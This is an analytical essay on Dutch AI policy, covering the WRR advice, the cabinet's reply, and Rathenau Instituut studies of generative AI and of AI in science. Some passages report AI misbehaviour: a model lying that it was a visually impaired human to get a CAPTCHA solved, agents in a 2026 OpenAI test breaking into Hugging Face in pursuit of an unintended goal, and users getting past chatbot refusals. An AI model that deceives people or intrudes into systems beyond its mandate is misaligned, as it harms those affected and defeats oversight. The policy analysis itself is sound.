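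A duty to register algorithms would not make everything public either. State Secretary Van Huffelen wanted the register to mention algorithms used by the police and the armed forces but to leave out details that could help people evade them. Amnesty International worried about this exception because algorithms can do the most damage to people's rights in law enforcement. Van Huffelen replied that the supervisor would always have full access. That is a reasonable safeguard if the supervisor has enough staff, but it replaces the public discussion the WRR wanted with private inspection.

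### The coordination centre

The WRR thought it too early for a ministry of AI or a special AI supervisor, but it considered the existing arrangements inadequate. Prins and colleagues proposed a centre where policy departments, supervisors and the agencies that carry out policy could meet regularly and learn from one another. The centre would gather knowledge, identify opportunities and risks, and help draw up the legislative agenda. If it worked well, it might later help prepare policy, and perhaps decide on it and carry it out.

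The WRR also wanted a ministerial sub-council for digitalisation, a group of ministers that prepares decisions for the full council of ministers. It considered the ministers' involvement essential. Officials running a centre on their own can notice a problem, but they cannot settle a dispute between two ministers or change policy quickly. In 2021 several ministries had a stake in almost every question about AI, so such disputes were likely.

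In a presentation for the House's committee for digital affairs, Prins and colleagues advised its members to think first about the functions they needed. They named five:

- bringing government organisations into contact with one another
- collecting expertise and following developments
- helping ministries make policy
- drawing politicians' attention to new developments
- acting as the official contact point under the AI Act

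They added that the centre could help the committee prepare its debates and publish a yearly "State of AI in the Netherlands". This was a shrewd argument to make to members of parliament, who have few staff of their own and would have gained a regular source of information besides the ministries' letters.

The cabinet declined both parts. It had chosen not to create a new sub-council when it took office, and it noted that it now had a state secretary responsible for the main lines of digital policy. Van Weerdenburg replied in the debate that the previous cabinet's state secretary had done the same work without the title. For coordination, the cabinet relied on the Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, a committee of directors-general from nearly all ministries that had started that summer. To support the committee, officials would hold regular meetings on AI, collect signals from supervisors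 and agencies, and track research and policy plans.

According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, a draft of the reply contained passages about a smaller version of the centre, an "AI unit" that would follow up the WRR's recommendation. The ministries could not agree on its form or on who would staff it, so officials rewrote the passages and left coordination to the regular meetings. The cabinet's public reply described the committee's advantages and did not mention the unit or the disagreement.

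There were reasonable arguments for the committee. AI is part of a wider digital policy that includes data, privacy and computer networks, and a separate centre might have isolated it from these areas. A new organisation would also have competed for specialists whom the government already found hard to recruit. But what happened to the AI unit supports the WRR's argument. Every ministry could agree that AI concerned everyone without having to give up staff for it.

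In the House, the PVV and the liberal party D66 both raised the idea of a centre again. Adriaansens considered a separate centre unnecessary. She said that the committee of directors-general coordinated the ministries. The Nederlandse AI Coalitie, with about 500 companies, universities and other organisations, brought together knowledge from outside government. A new directorate at the data protection authority coordinated the supervisors, with a budget of €1 million in 2023 and €3.6 million in 2024. Van Weerdenburg called this arrangement a patchwork and wanted one independent place where anyone could go with a question.

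These arrangements covered much of what the WRR had asked for, especially contact between organisations and the gathering of knowledge, but no group of ministers was responsible for assessing a new danger from AI and deciding together what to do about it. The committee's members were officials, the coalition partly served companies that wanted to sell or use AI, and the data protection authority was independent of the government and could not coordinate government policy.

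### The choice of an AI identity

The WRR used "AI identity" to mean the fields in which the Netherlands wants to develop and use AI. It reasoned that the government could not help every field adapt to AI, and that companies could do much of this themselves. But some important industries might fall behind, and so might public services where AI would be valuable to society but not very profitable. The WRR therefore advised the government to choose its fields, find out what each one lacked, and use its own purchasing to support them.

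Because AI affects so much, the cabinet refused to choose among sectors and preferred to pay for knowledge that many of them could use, on themes such as data sharing, human-centred AI, research and training. Partnerships of companies, universities and public bodies, helped by seven regional centres, would then apply this knowledge in at least energy, health care, transport and the technical industries.

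The cabinet kept the phrase "AI identity" but changed its meaning. It wrote that the core value of this identity was human-centred AI, meaning AI that is transparent, explainable and does not discriminate. Five research laboratories were working on the ethical, legal and social side of this, and a project on "the algorithmic society" had received €21.3 million. These aims are worthwhile, but they do not help a minister decide whether to spend the next million on hospitals or ports. Few European governments would reject them, so they also do little to give the country an identity of its own.

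The disagreement goes back to the WRR's own comparison of AI to electricity. If the comparison holds, the cabinet had a point, since a government in 1900 would have been wrong to support electricity only for farming and shipbuilding. The WRR answered that general knowledge is not enough, because each field needs its own adaptations. Better rules for sharing patient records, for example, don't help a logistics company. A small country that spreads its money over every field may end up with many pilot projects and few working systems.

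ChatGPT came out within two months of the cabinet's reply, and one type of model proved useful in offices, schools and software companies. A list of fields drawn up in 2022 might have missed much of this, which gives some support to the cabinet's caution. But the government could have revised the list later.

The cabinet was less reluctant to choose in foreign policy. As part of its AI diplomacy, it had decided to strengthen the exchange of knowledge with the United States and Singapore in particular, and to give priority to Germany, France and Belgium within Europe. In October 2025 the government also published an industrial policy "with focus", which the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken cited in its account of support for Dutch and European AI. That policy includes digital services, a broad category that covers a large part of what AI companies do. The government had accepted the need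 to set priorities for industry in general, but not for the use of AI in particular fields.

### Advanced models

None of the eleven recommendations is for the government to test advanced AI models, restrain their development or prepare for a loss of control. Recommendation 10, that the country must be able to defend itself in the age of AI, sounds closest, but it concerns threats from other governments. Prins and colleagues wanted the Netherlands to find out which means foreign powers use and how these could put pressure on its democracy. They named social media, sensors in infrastructure, operating systems and communication systems as weak points.

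In their letter to the prime minister, they also ask for investment in more knowledge of AI's *veiligheidsrisico's*, a word that covers both safety and security risks. They mention these risks in the same sentence as AI diplomacy, as part of the government's international work, and the report's summary explains them in terms of foreign states. The word could in principle also cover a model that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, but in this context it is probably not a call for testing models.

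Two other recommendations could have helped here. Feedback between developers, users and the people affected would reveal many faults, but only once a system is in use. The coordination centre was the part of the advice that could best have made up for what the WRR had left out, but the cabinet turned it down. The WRR expected the centre to identify new risks and bring them to politicians' attention, and its staff could have taken up advanced models as these became more capable.

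The omission was not unusual in 2021. No government then had a public institute for testing advanced models, and Britain set up the first in November 2023. The restraints the Dutch cabinet discussed in its reply were limits on particular uses of AI. It expected the AI Act to ban police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. It wanted every type of weapon to remain subject to human judgement, but called autonomous weapons indispensable for defending the kingdom and its allies.

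The cabinet also repeated the least careful part of the WRR's treatment of future dangers. It described demystification as a response to unfounded fears and doomsday scenarios, and to inflated expectations. It did not mention the danger the WRR had considered realistic, a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal.

That danger came up in the debate of January 2023. Queeny Rajkowski of the governing party VVD, speaking also for the Party for the Animals, asked how to build advanced AI so that it always acts on values people consider important, using the English term "value alignment". Adriaansens thanked her for an "innovative suggestion" and promised to take it into the European negotiations. The WRR report under discussion had explained the problem under the same name fourteen months earlier.

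Van Huffelen told the House that she worried more about social media, where nobody could see why one person received different information from another, than about ChatGPT. She had asked ChatGPT whether the data protection authority had enough staff and received a well-phrased but empty answer. Her ranking was sensible for ChatGPT as it was that month. She added that other forms of AI would no doubt appear within a month, some of them perhaps very nasty, but the cabinet's reply contained no plan for examining them. The proposal for a Dutch AI safety institute came in the cabinet's AI vision of 2026.

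## The Rathenau Instituut's 2023 report on generative AI

The WRR had finished its advice a year before ChatGPT came out. The Ministry of the Interior asked the Rathenau Instituut to study generative AI. The institute's report, *Generatieve AI*, appeared in December 2023, a month before the government presented its own vision on the subject. An updated English edition, *Generative AI*, followed in March 2024.

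Both editions open with a disagreement among experts. Some think computers are becoming so powerful that they threaten humanity's survival, while others think this is exaggerated or point to nearer problems such as prejudiced and incorrect output. The researchers do not settle the disagreement, and nearly everything they analyse and recommend concerns harms that exist whichever side is right.

### How the institute made the scan

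For this Rathenau Scan, five researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts and held a workshop with twelve officials from five ministries. Half of the officials came from the ministry that had asked for the study. Two AI professors checked the chapter on the technology, and a lawyer checked the chapters on public values and policy.

Most of the eight experts were legal scholars or ethicists, and only one, Pim Haselager, was a professor of AI. Two had links with the WRR's project. Haroon Sheikh had co-written *Mission AI*, and Catelijne Muller had put superintelligence on her list of topics at the project's opening meeting in 2018. Judging by their jobs, none of the eight built large models or specialised in keeping advanced AI under control.

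The literature search had the same emphasis. The researchers looked for articles on generative AI and language models using terms such as "ethical", "moral", "societal" and "social risks", but did not list "catastrophic", "control" or "alignment". Such a search is likely to find many papers on bias and few on whether people could stop a system that pursued the wrong goal.

The researchers acknowledge two other limits. Few empirical studies of generative AI in use existed in 2023, so most of the articles they read tried to predict its effects or judge its ethics. They also had no room for a full analysis of the relevant policy, so their conclusion that policy may fall short is an informed judgement rather than the result of testing each law against each risk.

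### How the systems work and what was new

A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, calculates which word is most likely to come next. After "The Pope believes in", the most likely next word is "God". The same method works for sounds in a piece of music or pixels in an image. This method became much more effective with the *transformer*, a design that can process far more text than earlier programs and weigh which parts of the context matter. A transformer can use the rest of the page to interpret a sentence, as people often need to do.

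The Rathenau Instituut divides the development of a system into five phases:

1. *Collection.* Developers gather enormous amounts of text, images and video, much of it from the internet.
2. *Curation.* People and algorithms filter the data, for instance by removing duplicates or making personal data anonymous.
3. *Training.* The program finds patterns in the data and stores them in billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.
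4. *Fine-tuning.* Developers adapt the model to particular tasks, such as medical questions, and people rate its answers so that it produces fewer offensive or illegal ones.
5. *Use.* A company builds the model into a chatbot, an image generator or a search engine.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The institute gives estimates for its successor, GPT-4, that range from 1.75 trillion to a quintillion. The highest estimate is more than half a million times the lowest, so outsiders evidently knew very little about how OpenAI had built the model.

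According to the institute, these systems differ from earlier AI in three ways. They are much better at language, they can handle many kinds of material, and one general training prepares them for a wide range of tasks. The general training matters most for policy, because a fault in the underlying model can pass into everything other companies build on it. The institute applies this description loosely, since it also counts DeepMind's AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins.

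Because the systems work with probabilities, they sometimes invent facts. When Google introduced its chatbot Bard in the Netherlands, Bard named Hugo de Jonge, a Christian Democrat minister, as lead candidate of the liberal VVD. Even developers only partly understand how their models produce an answer. Researchers used to think that large models could acquire a skill suddenly, but in 2023 a Stanford team measured progress in other ways and found that the skills developed gradually. Testers have a better chance of noticing a dangerous skill that develops this way.

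The institute judged the technology not yet good enough for important processes such as medical diagnosis. It was equally doubtful about using it for battlefield decisions, where an invented fact could lead to deaths.

### Known risks and new ones

The researchers group the risks under safety, human-centredness and justice, and treat democracy as a concern common to all three. They also distinguish the problems that generative AI makes worse from those that had played little or no part in Dutch AI policy over the previous four years.

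Privacy, discrimination and security are among the known problems. Cloning a voice required about two minutes of sound in 2021, but only a few seconds by 2023. OpenAI had said it could not delete or correct personal data in its models on request, although European law gives people rights over such data. Criminals could ask a chatbot for malicious software or for advice on making bombs and dangerous chemicals. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users often find a way around this. The institute does not discuss how many people an attacker could kill with such help, so it leaves open whether this is a catastrophic risk or an ordinary police matter.

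Copyright was one of the newer concerns. Developers had trained their models on the work of many writers, artists and programmers, often without asking. Under Dutch copyright law, makers who do not want this are expected to object, but they cannot easily find out whether a developer has used their work. Developers also cannot simply remove a style from a trained model. The institute asks politicians to choose between copyright law that favours AI and copyright law that protects makers.

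Another concern was the effect of generative AI on human development. A pupil who lets a chatbot write every essay may never learn to judge whether an essay is good. People were already using the chatbot Replika as a friend, and one man had made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. Snapchat's chatbot had offered to meet children in real life, a problem the company has since corrected. The evidence here is mostly anecdotal. For example, the researchers ask whether a chatbot that imitates a dead person helps someone to grieve, but could not point to a study that answers the question.

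Under justice, the institute asks who benefits from generative AI and who is harmed by it. Researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania calculated that the technology could automate at least a tenth of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs, though a tenth of someone's tasks may be little more than writing routine emails. The International Labour Organization expected it mainly to support workers. The institute also points to people who already do badly paid work for AI companies, such as refugees who sort through hateful or obscene material to make the models' output acceptable.

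Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, about three times as much as training BLOOM, an open model made by a group of scientists and developers. One study estimated that a conversation of 20 to 50 answers uses about half a litre of cooling water. These figures are rough and give little indication of the technology's total environmental impact, because there was no standard way to measure it.

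Generative AI threatens democracy in two ways. First, anyone can now produce false news cheaply or flood a public consultation with invented submissions. In August 2023 NewsGuard, an American organisation that monitors news sites, found 37 sites that used chatbots to rewrite other media's articles. By March 2024 it had counted 739 AI-generated news sites with little or no human supervision. The counts use different criteria, so they do not prove a twentyfold increase, and neither measures how many people believed what they read. Second, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta decide what models are trained on, which requests they refuse and who may use them. Schools, hospitals and universities come to depend on those decisions without a say in them.

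Much of this continues the institute's work from 2017. The scan covers all four values that *Opwaarderen* had found under pressure, including privacy and equal treatment. Policymakers had since acted on many of the concerns, with European laws on digital services and markets and a Dutch digital policy that paid more attention to public values, so the question in 2023 was whether the new rules were good enough. The institute had become more cautious on one point, human contact. Its other 2017 report, on human rights and robots, proposed a right to meaningful human contact. In the scan, the institute describes chatbots that replace friends and partners, but only asks what people would consider desirable.

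### Discrimination, from the training data to the law

The researchers trace discrimination from cause to remedy more completely than any other risk. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applications. The model was trained on texts that contain old prejudices, and some groups hardly appear in its data. For example, there are more medical data on men than on women, and relatively few web pages in smaller languages. The ranking may therefore put some applicants at a disadvantage, although nobody intended it. The same model may also advise a doctor or a teacher, so the same bias can affect medicine and education.

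Developers try to correct this by hiring people, often in low-wage countries, to judge the output. Cleaning the training data would be better, but the available techniques for doing so carefully work only on smaller collections. The Rathenau Instituut concludes that nobody can yet guarantee that a generative AI system does not discriminate.

Dutch and European law already prohibit discrimination, and the AI Act was to add checks in advance. If recruitment counted as a high-risk use, the developer would have to document the risks to fundamental rights and take measures against bias. The developer or an independent body would then assess whether the system met the requirements. The European Parliament also wanted the employer to examine the risks of its own use of the system. A supervisor could investigate afterwards and take the system off the market.

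The institute sees three weak points in this arrangement. Most companies know little about human rights, and supervisors would have to watch a great many companies. The third and more fundamental problem is deciding what level of discrimination is acceptable, and to whom. This is harder than checking whether a gas cylinder meets a safety standard. One method of detecting bias might compare how many men and women get an interview, while another compares only applicants with similar qualifications. These methods rest on different ideas of fairness, and a system may pass one test and fail the other.

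In practice, standards organisations and judges will decide, but the institute wants politicians and citizens to take part too. It suggests that supervisors could approve systems before release, or that developers of high-impact systems could at least be required to consult them. It also calls for research into detecting bias in large datasets. But it leaves the hardest decision, what to do if no system can meet the requirements, to the government. The government could keep these models out of recruitment altogether or accept some discrimination. To choose, a minister would want to know whether the models discriminate more than the human recruiters they replace, but the researchers do not make that comparison.

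### Humanity's survival

The scan deals with existential risk, general AI or loss of control in four places:

- *The introduction* reports that some experts fear for humanity's survival and others disagree.
- *A box on artificial general intelligence* explains the fear and the criticism of it.
- *The section on reliability* gives an example of a model that deceived a person.
- *The conclusion* mentions the disagreement again, together with the dispute over how capable the technology really is.

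Together these passages fill less than a page of a main text of about forty pages, and most of the explanation is in the box. Some experts see generative AI as a step towards systems that are good enough at many tasks to act with great autonomy. Such systems might pursue goals on a large scale that neither developers nor users had in mind. The institute calls this the "alignment" problem, and it is the danger the WRR had illustrated with King Midas. Critics consider the development towards general AI speculative and think that talk about it distracts from unreliable answers, disinformation, bias and lack of transparency.

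The institute takes no side on what the models may become, but writes that they are already no longer "narrow" AI and already affect the economy and society. This was a reasonable position for a short study, and more careful than the WRR's advice to puncture doomsday scenarios, because the institute does not treat a disputed forecast as a myth.

A drawback of this neutrality is that the reader learns that experts disagree but hardly learns why. The scan has 160 footnotes, but the box has none and names no expert on either side. A politician could not tell from it whether the worried experts were a handful or a large part of the field, or what evidence might change anyone's mind. The box also presents the dispute mainly as being about whether general AI will come. It does not address whether people could stop a system that pursued the wrong goal, which is the more useful question for a government.

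The section on reliability describes a model that needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots, and asked a person to solve it. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it was a human with a visual impairment. The researchers write that there are more such examples, and that these explain why some parties fear a long-term danger that no one can assess. Their source is an article about OpenAI checking whether GPT-4 could take over the world, but they cite it only for the lie.

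The Dutch and English editions differ slightly here. In the Dutch edition, the Rathenau Instituut makes clear that "existential" is the worried parties' own word for the risk. This is less clear in the English translation. The Dutch conclusion also leaves open whether the familiar problems of privacy, discrimination and safety are what matters or whether these systems threaten humanity's existence. In the English conclusion, some experts pay attention to the first subject and others to the second. Neither version allows for the possibility that both dangers are real.

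A few lines later, the researchers state their own conclusions and no longer mention the threat to humanity. Their examples of new risks are the loss of ownership and the disruption of human development.

### What the policy options would do about loss of control

The institute offers the government five options. None of them is about loss of control, but several could help with it.

| Option | Main proposals | Possible use against loss of control |
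|---|---|---|
| Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market | Checks before release, strong supervisors, perhaps permits | Considerable for products on the market, little before release unless permits are required |
| Make legal frameworks future-proof | Review of the rules on data, discrimination, safety, disinformation, copyright and competition | Small, though the institute asks how much insight into models politicians want |
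| Invest in international AI policy | Treaties, European rules and codes of conduct for companies | Potentially large, since the leading developers are abroad |
| Set an agenda for socially responsible generative AI | Public and open models, research, monitoring by sector | Research into how models work could help |
| Encourage public debate | Education, and discussion of where people want these systems | Indirect |

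In the Dutch edition, the institute compares the power to remove a product to a brake that society can pull. This comparison suits an open model much less than a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, because users may already have copied the open model. The institute recommends open-source development to reduce the power of large companies, but does not discuss how anyone would recall an open model that proved dangerous.

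The permit system would go furthest, because a supervisor could refuse a model before the public had access to it. The institute mentions it only as one way to strengthen the AI Act and does not specify which models would need a permit or which abilities a supervisor should test for.

The government was also considering a "rapid response team" of experts that would advise on generative AI and might be able to intervene quickly. The plan was vague, and the institute sensibly asked what intervening would mean and how the team would relate to supervisors and to democratic control. But the team was the closest thing in the scan to an emergency service for AI, and the institute did not propose a better version of it.

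The international option also focuses on familiar harms. It covers codes of conduct, human rights, exploitation and the environment, but does not mention the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, a month before the Dutch edition came out. The Netherlands and other countries signed a declaration there about the possibility of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models.

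European negotiators agreed on the AI Act after the Dutch edition appeared, so the Rathenau Instituut added to the English edition that makers of "high impact" models will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Those risks might include loss of control, but the institute notes that researchers are still working out how to measure such models' abilities and that some risks may fall outside the rules. The revision was hasty, since the institute left in a footnote warning that the law may fail if the negotiators do not agree in December.

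The budget for a public alternative is also small by the institute's own figures. The economics ministry had set aside €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for government, universities and public services. The institute estimated that training a model like those of the large companies costs about $100 million. GPT-NL could still be useful for work in Dutch with sensitive data, but on that budget it could hardly end the country's dependence on the companies with the most capable models.

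### Restraint while the rules are unfinished

The institute's main conclusion is that existing and planned policy, including the AI Act, may be unable to cope with generative AI. It wants the government to review Dutch and European policy and tighten it where necessary. In the meantime, it says, the government should support supervisors as much as possible, make arrangements with developers and warn the public.

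Because new policy takes time, the institute also addresses users. The firmest wording in its news article about the scan is the headline, *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*. Research coordinator Linda Kool explains in the article that until policy takes effect, every citizen and organisation has to ask whether they can use the technology responsibly. The institute asks the same question in the scan, where it reports that some researchers refuse to use generative AI and that UNESCO advises against it in the education of children under 13. The institute does not tell anyone to stop using the technology. A hospital could, for example, still decide to use a chatbot for appointment letters but not for diagnoses.

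Organisations can follow this advice without first settling the dispute about extinction. A hospital that keeps an unreliable system away from diagnosis protects its patients whether general AI arrives in five years, in fifty or never. People who think the fear of extinction is a fantasy can support restraint because of bias and errors, while those who share the fear can support it because it makes society less dependent on systems that nobody fully understands. Restraint is also easy to reverse, since an organisation that waits a year can still adopt the technology. One that has dismissed its translators and rebuilt its procedures around a chatbot will find it hard to go back.

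But waiting has disadvantages, which the institute hardly weighs against the risks. It cites a study in which an AI system gave customer-service workers suggestions during calls, and the least experienced benefited most. It also describes systems that turn brain activity into text and could help paralysed people communicate. A general call for restraint applies equally to these uses and to a pupil using AI to write an essay.

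Individuals also find it difficult to hold back when others don't, as the institute's comparison with the mobile phone shows. People bought phones because they were useful, and once everybody had one, going without became almost impossible. An employee whose colleagues all write their reports with AI faces similar pressure. For restraint to last, a school or ministry would have to set rules for everyone in it, and the government could do this for its own organisations without waiting for the EU.

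The Rathenau Instituut assumed in its advice that the wait would be temporary. Because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the wait will last at least four years from the scan's publication.

Restraint by users does little to prevent catastrophic risk. A Dutch hospital's caution does not stop a criminal from asking a chatbot about chemicals or slow down a laboratory in California. The danger described in the box on general AI comes from what developers build and what their systems can do. Lower demand might in theory reduce funding for such work, but the Netherlands is a small market. The call for restraint therefore avoids the dispute about extinction partly because restraint would make little difference if the worried experts were right.

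### Systems that act without a user

The institute defined generative AI as systems that create content at a user's request. It expected them to improve and to work with other programs more often, and it mentioned models that could book a flight or trade shares. But it described four roles for the technology, as a learning tool, a production tool, a problem solver and an experience. In all four, a person asks for something and then decides what to do with the answer.

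By 2026 that description no longer covered the most capable systems. In METR's tests, the best models could now complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person many hours, up from a few minutes when the report was written. The advice to use a system responsibly is harder to follow when it does so much work on its own, because it takes many steps that nobody checks. A person can read a summary before sending it, but can't easily follow hundreds of actions on a computer network.

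The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also exposed a gap in the policy options. The institute's brake applies to products that a company has brought to market, and its call for restraint is meant for people who use them. Neither covered the attack, because the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI that involved no marketed product or users. The agents were pursuing a goal that their developer had not intended. The institute had described this danger in its box on general AI, although nobody had established that the agents were general AI. It had also mentioned alignment among existing problems in its section on reliability, which turned out to be the better place for it.

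## The Rathenau Instituut's study of AI in scientific research

The Rathenau Instituut's 2023 scan dealt mainly with problems that users of generative AI already had or would soon have. In June 2025 the institute began a project on AI in a single field, scientific research, that looks ahead to 2040. *AI and Science*, the project's page on the website of EPTA, a network of European technology assessment offices, lists three questions the institute wanted to answer: how AI is changing the nature of scientific knowledge, how scientists can keep checking the quality of that knowledge, and what skills they will need.

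The project built on an earlier foresight study, *Knowledge of the Future* (Diederen, Hessels and van Tooren, 2024), which named digitalisation and AI as one of four developments that are changing how science works. The project used the same four levels of analysis: the research process, the organisation of science, its relationship with society, and the international position of Dutch science.

### The risks the project names

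The institute held a meeting on the project on 31 March 2026. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Beleidsinterventies voor wenselijke inzet van GenAI in het wetenschapssysteem van de toekomst* (2026), a note for the participants, it grants that generative AI can speed up, deepen and enrich research. It also names five problems:

- *Reliability.* Models make things up, including references. The weekly De Groene Amsterdammer and Utrecht University checked more than 100,000 journal articles, as Metro's *Veel AI-spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026) recounts. In 2023 one article in 1,400 cited a study that did not exist. In early 2026 it was one in 200.
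- *Traceability.* Other scientists must be able to follow how a researcher reached a result, which is difficult if nobody knows how a chatbot arrived at its answer.
- *Dependence on suppliers.* The most widely used systems belong to a handful of American companies.
- *Energy use.* The 2023 scan had already raised this problem.
- *Exploitation.* This concerns the badly paid people, also mentioned in the scan, who sort disturbing material for the developers.

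The invented references are still rare, and anyone can expose one by looking it up. They are more worrying as a sign of other problems. Bert Seghers, who chairs a European network on research integrity, asked what they imply about the parts of a paper that are harder to check.

In *Universities must act now to regulate AI-use in science* (2026), a researcher at the institute doubts that individual scientists should have to weigh all this themselves. Dutch universities advise their staff against using tools like ChatGPT but let them decide, and a young scientist who needs one more publication for a permanent job would find it hard not to use them. The researcher wants universities to set rules quickly, and wants parliament to first settle the political question of how much faster science needs to go and what the country will accept in return.

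All five problems exist today. The institute also looked at 2040 because the Dutch discussion concentrated on current uses, although the longer-term development of AI was very uncertain.

### Reasoning back from 2040

The institute chose a method called backcasting. A forecaster starts from the present and asks what is likely to happen. Someone who uses backcasting starts from a future that people want and asks what would have to happen to get there. The institute went through five steps:

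1. It interviewed experts, analysed documents and attended other organisations' meetings to collect ideas about what a good future for science would look like.
2. It combined these ideas into three futures, each coherent but very different from the others, and had stakeholders test them at a workshop on 1 December 2025.
3. At the March meeting about 25 experts, divided into one table per future, worked out what would have to change by 2040, which policy measures that required, and who should take them.
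4. The whole group then compared the futures, looking for conflicts and for measures worth taking whichever future one prefers.
5. The institute analysed the results for a final report on measures and political choices.

In one of the desired futures, people rather than AI systems again review every scientific paper thoroughly in 2040. They can manage this only if there are fewer papers, so universities might cap the number each researcher may publish, and research funders would have to stop rewarding volume. Working back from the long-term goal in this way identifies a decision that a funder could take next year.

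The institute says it uses the method because it breaks people's habitual ways of thinking about the future and helps identify "no regret" options, the measures that make sense in any case. A third reason follows from the institute's view that scientists, policymakers and institutions help to shape generative AI. A forecast can too easily make their choices seem irrelevant.

Because its method focuses on a desired future, the institute also doesn't have to predict how capable AI will become. The WRR avoided that prediction too, by drawing lessons from the steam engine and electricity. Neither body had to estimate how likely a bad outcome was.

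### Three desirable futures

In *accelerating science*, the main values are renewal and speed. The Rathenau Instituut imagines that every researcher has a "personal research twin", an AI system that learns from the researcher's own work, the literature of the field and earlier choices of method. It tracks new publications, checks hunches against existing knowledge and warns of dead ends. The researcher defines the problem and judges the results. Scientists exchange standardised, machine-readable data and discuss its meaning on separate platforms, so the traditional paper disappears. Scientists no longer always need a full theoretical explanation if a prediction holds up across several models and datasets.

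According to the Rathenau Instituut's report of the meeting, *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst* (2026), the experts at this table wanted universities to retrain researchers to direct a team of AI models. Publishers would have to build the new system of communication. Funders would pay for data, infrastructure and models instead of people and projects, and the education ministry could take the lead in drawing up a common vision.

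*Shared science* is open and inclusive. AI translates between languages and disciplines, so citizens can take part in research as equals, for instance by interpreting results or training models. Communities of citizens and public organisations own the models, which are open source. To get there, the experts wanted careers that let researchers move between science and other work, a new way of assessing research, money for citizen science, and lessons about AI for researchers and citizens.

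In *craft science*, researchers value care and independence. They use AI selectively, and only models they can explain and have tested extensively. Universities build the most important tools in their own workshops. The experts at this table proposed strict codes of conduct, training from the bachelor's degree onwards, the cap on publications, and more money for science as a whole.

The institute describes drawbacks to these futures. Craft science means accepting delays, even in research on diseases. In accelerating science, discoveries and their harmful effects both reach society sooner, and the harmful effects become less predictable.

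### What the experts made of them

Some of the experts wanted to combine the futures, for example by giving a careful researcher a research twin. They saw cultural change and transparency as common ground, which gives a minister little to act on. Training is a more useful candidate for a no-regret measure, since the experts at all three tables asked for it, although they wanted to teach different things.

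Others thought the differences between accelerating, shared and craft science mattered most. Shared science would almost abolish the distinction between professional and amateur researchers and leave no room for fundamental research as it exists now. Accelerating science requires spending on data and stronger models, while craft science requires spending on people. Backcasting works well here because it shows that a dispute about AI in universities is partly an old dispute about what science is for.

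The organisers also asked about a fourth future, in which science bans generative AI altogether. Most participants disliked it because they thought Dutch science would be in an international "vacuum" and miss an opportunity. A few thought it was still worth developing as a comparison for the other three.

The experts then discussed what might disrupt their plans. They worried about public trust in science, which politics had damaged in the United States, and asked what to do if the technology stagnated. Some believed that generative AI had already reached its limit. That was a risky judgement even then, and the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose steeply over the next six months. The institute's report of the meeting contains no discussion of what to do if AI improved much faster than expected.

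### Ten mathematicians and physicists

Alongside its work on 2040, the Rathenau Instituut published a series of articles on how scientists use AI now. For the fifth, *AI in de wetenschap 5* (8 October 2026), it interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. They hardly work with empirical data, so the best-known use of AI in science, finding patterns in large datasets, is less useful to them.

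They nevertheless use it in almost every phase of their research. They use chatbots to summarise articles, test ideas, such as whether a method might solve a problem, and polish their texts. They use specialised models to write code or do calculations. In a few cases, the scientists experiment with AI agents. In theoretical physics, a group of agents can start an entire research process by narrowing down the question, generating data, writing code and helping with the article.

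Most of these tools are commercial products from American companies, and a few come from China. The scientists often pay for subscriptions themselves, so dependence on suppliers has grown partly without any university deciding on it.

The interviews are most useful for explaining why scientists use AI even though they know the risks. They have to publish a lot and review many articles by others, a workload that AI has increased, and they use AI to keep up. Those in small specialisms are also competing with a few colleagues abroad for the next breakthrough, and some use a chatbot to discuss questions that hardly anyone nearby understands. With only ten interviewees, the study cannot show how common any of this is. But their accounts explain why warnings alone change little, since a scientist who slows down bears the disadvantage personally, while the damage to the literature affects everyone.

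The institute cites the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, in which a group of mathematicians warned that AI puts their field's core values under pressure and stressed that mathematics is about human understanding. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology says that an AI-generated proof can look flawless and still be completely wrong. Some of the ten scientists rely on a model to find errors in the logic or calculations of articles they review. If the author also used AI to write the proof, an error could get past both author and reviewer without anyone having understood the argument.

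Mathematics has a partial remedy that most other sciences lack, because a computer can check a proof step by step if it is written in a suitable form. Two days before the article came out, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), many of them with proofs in such a form. The check can establish that a proof is correct, but it does not give anyone the understanding that the declaration is about.

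### The final report

The final report, *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* ("Control over AI in science"), came out on schedule in the autumn of 2026. According to *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Monterie, 2026), the report's main finding is that Dutch experts are deeply divided over the role generative AI should play in science. The institute urges them to make choices soon, because they may not be able to later.

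The study lists seven themes that need decisions: scientific integrity, the training of researchers, the publication system, funding, how universities recognise and reward staff, relations with society and business, and technological infrastructure. The institute welcomes the guidelines that universities and others are drawing up but considers them insufficient, because careers, funding and publishing were overloaded before AI arrived. The interviews support this view. A rule against careless use of chatbots will not help much while scientists still need to publish more.

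According to Monterie, the scenarios for 2040 now range from science built around AI to science that uses little of it, with a legal ban on irresponsible use. This ban is stricter than the codes of conduct the craft table proposed in March, but far less strict than the complete ban most of the experts rejected.

### Automated research and dangerous knowledge

The project includes a mild form of AI that automates research. The research twin and the team of models do much of the work in accelerating science, while a person remains in charge. The institute assumes that AI will speed up work on well-defined questions most and that open or vague ones will still need human judgement. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents handled the engineering but not the research as a whole, fits this assumption.

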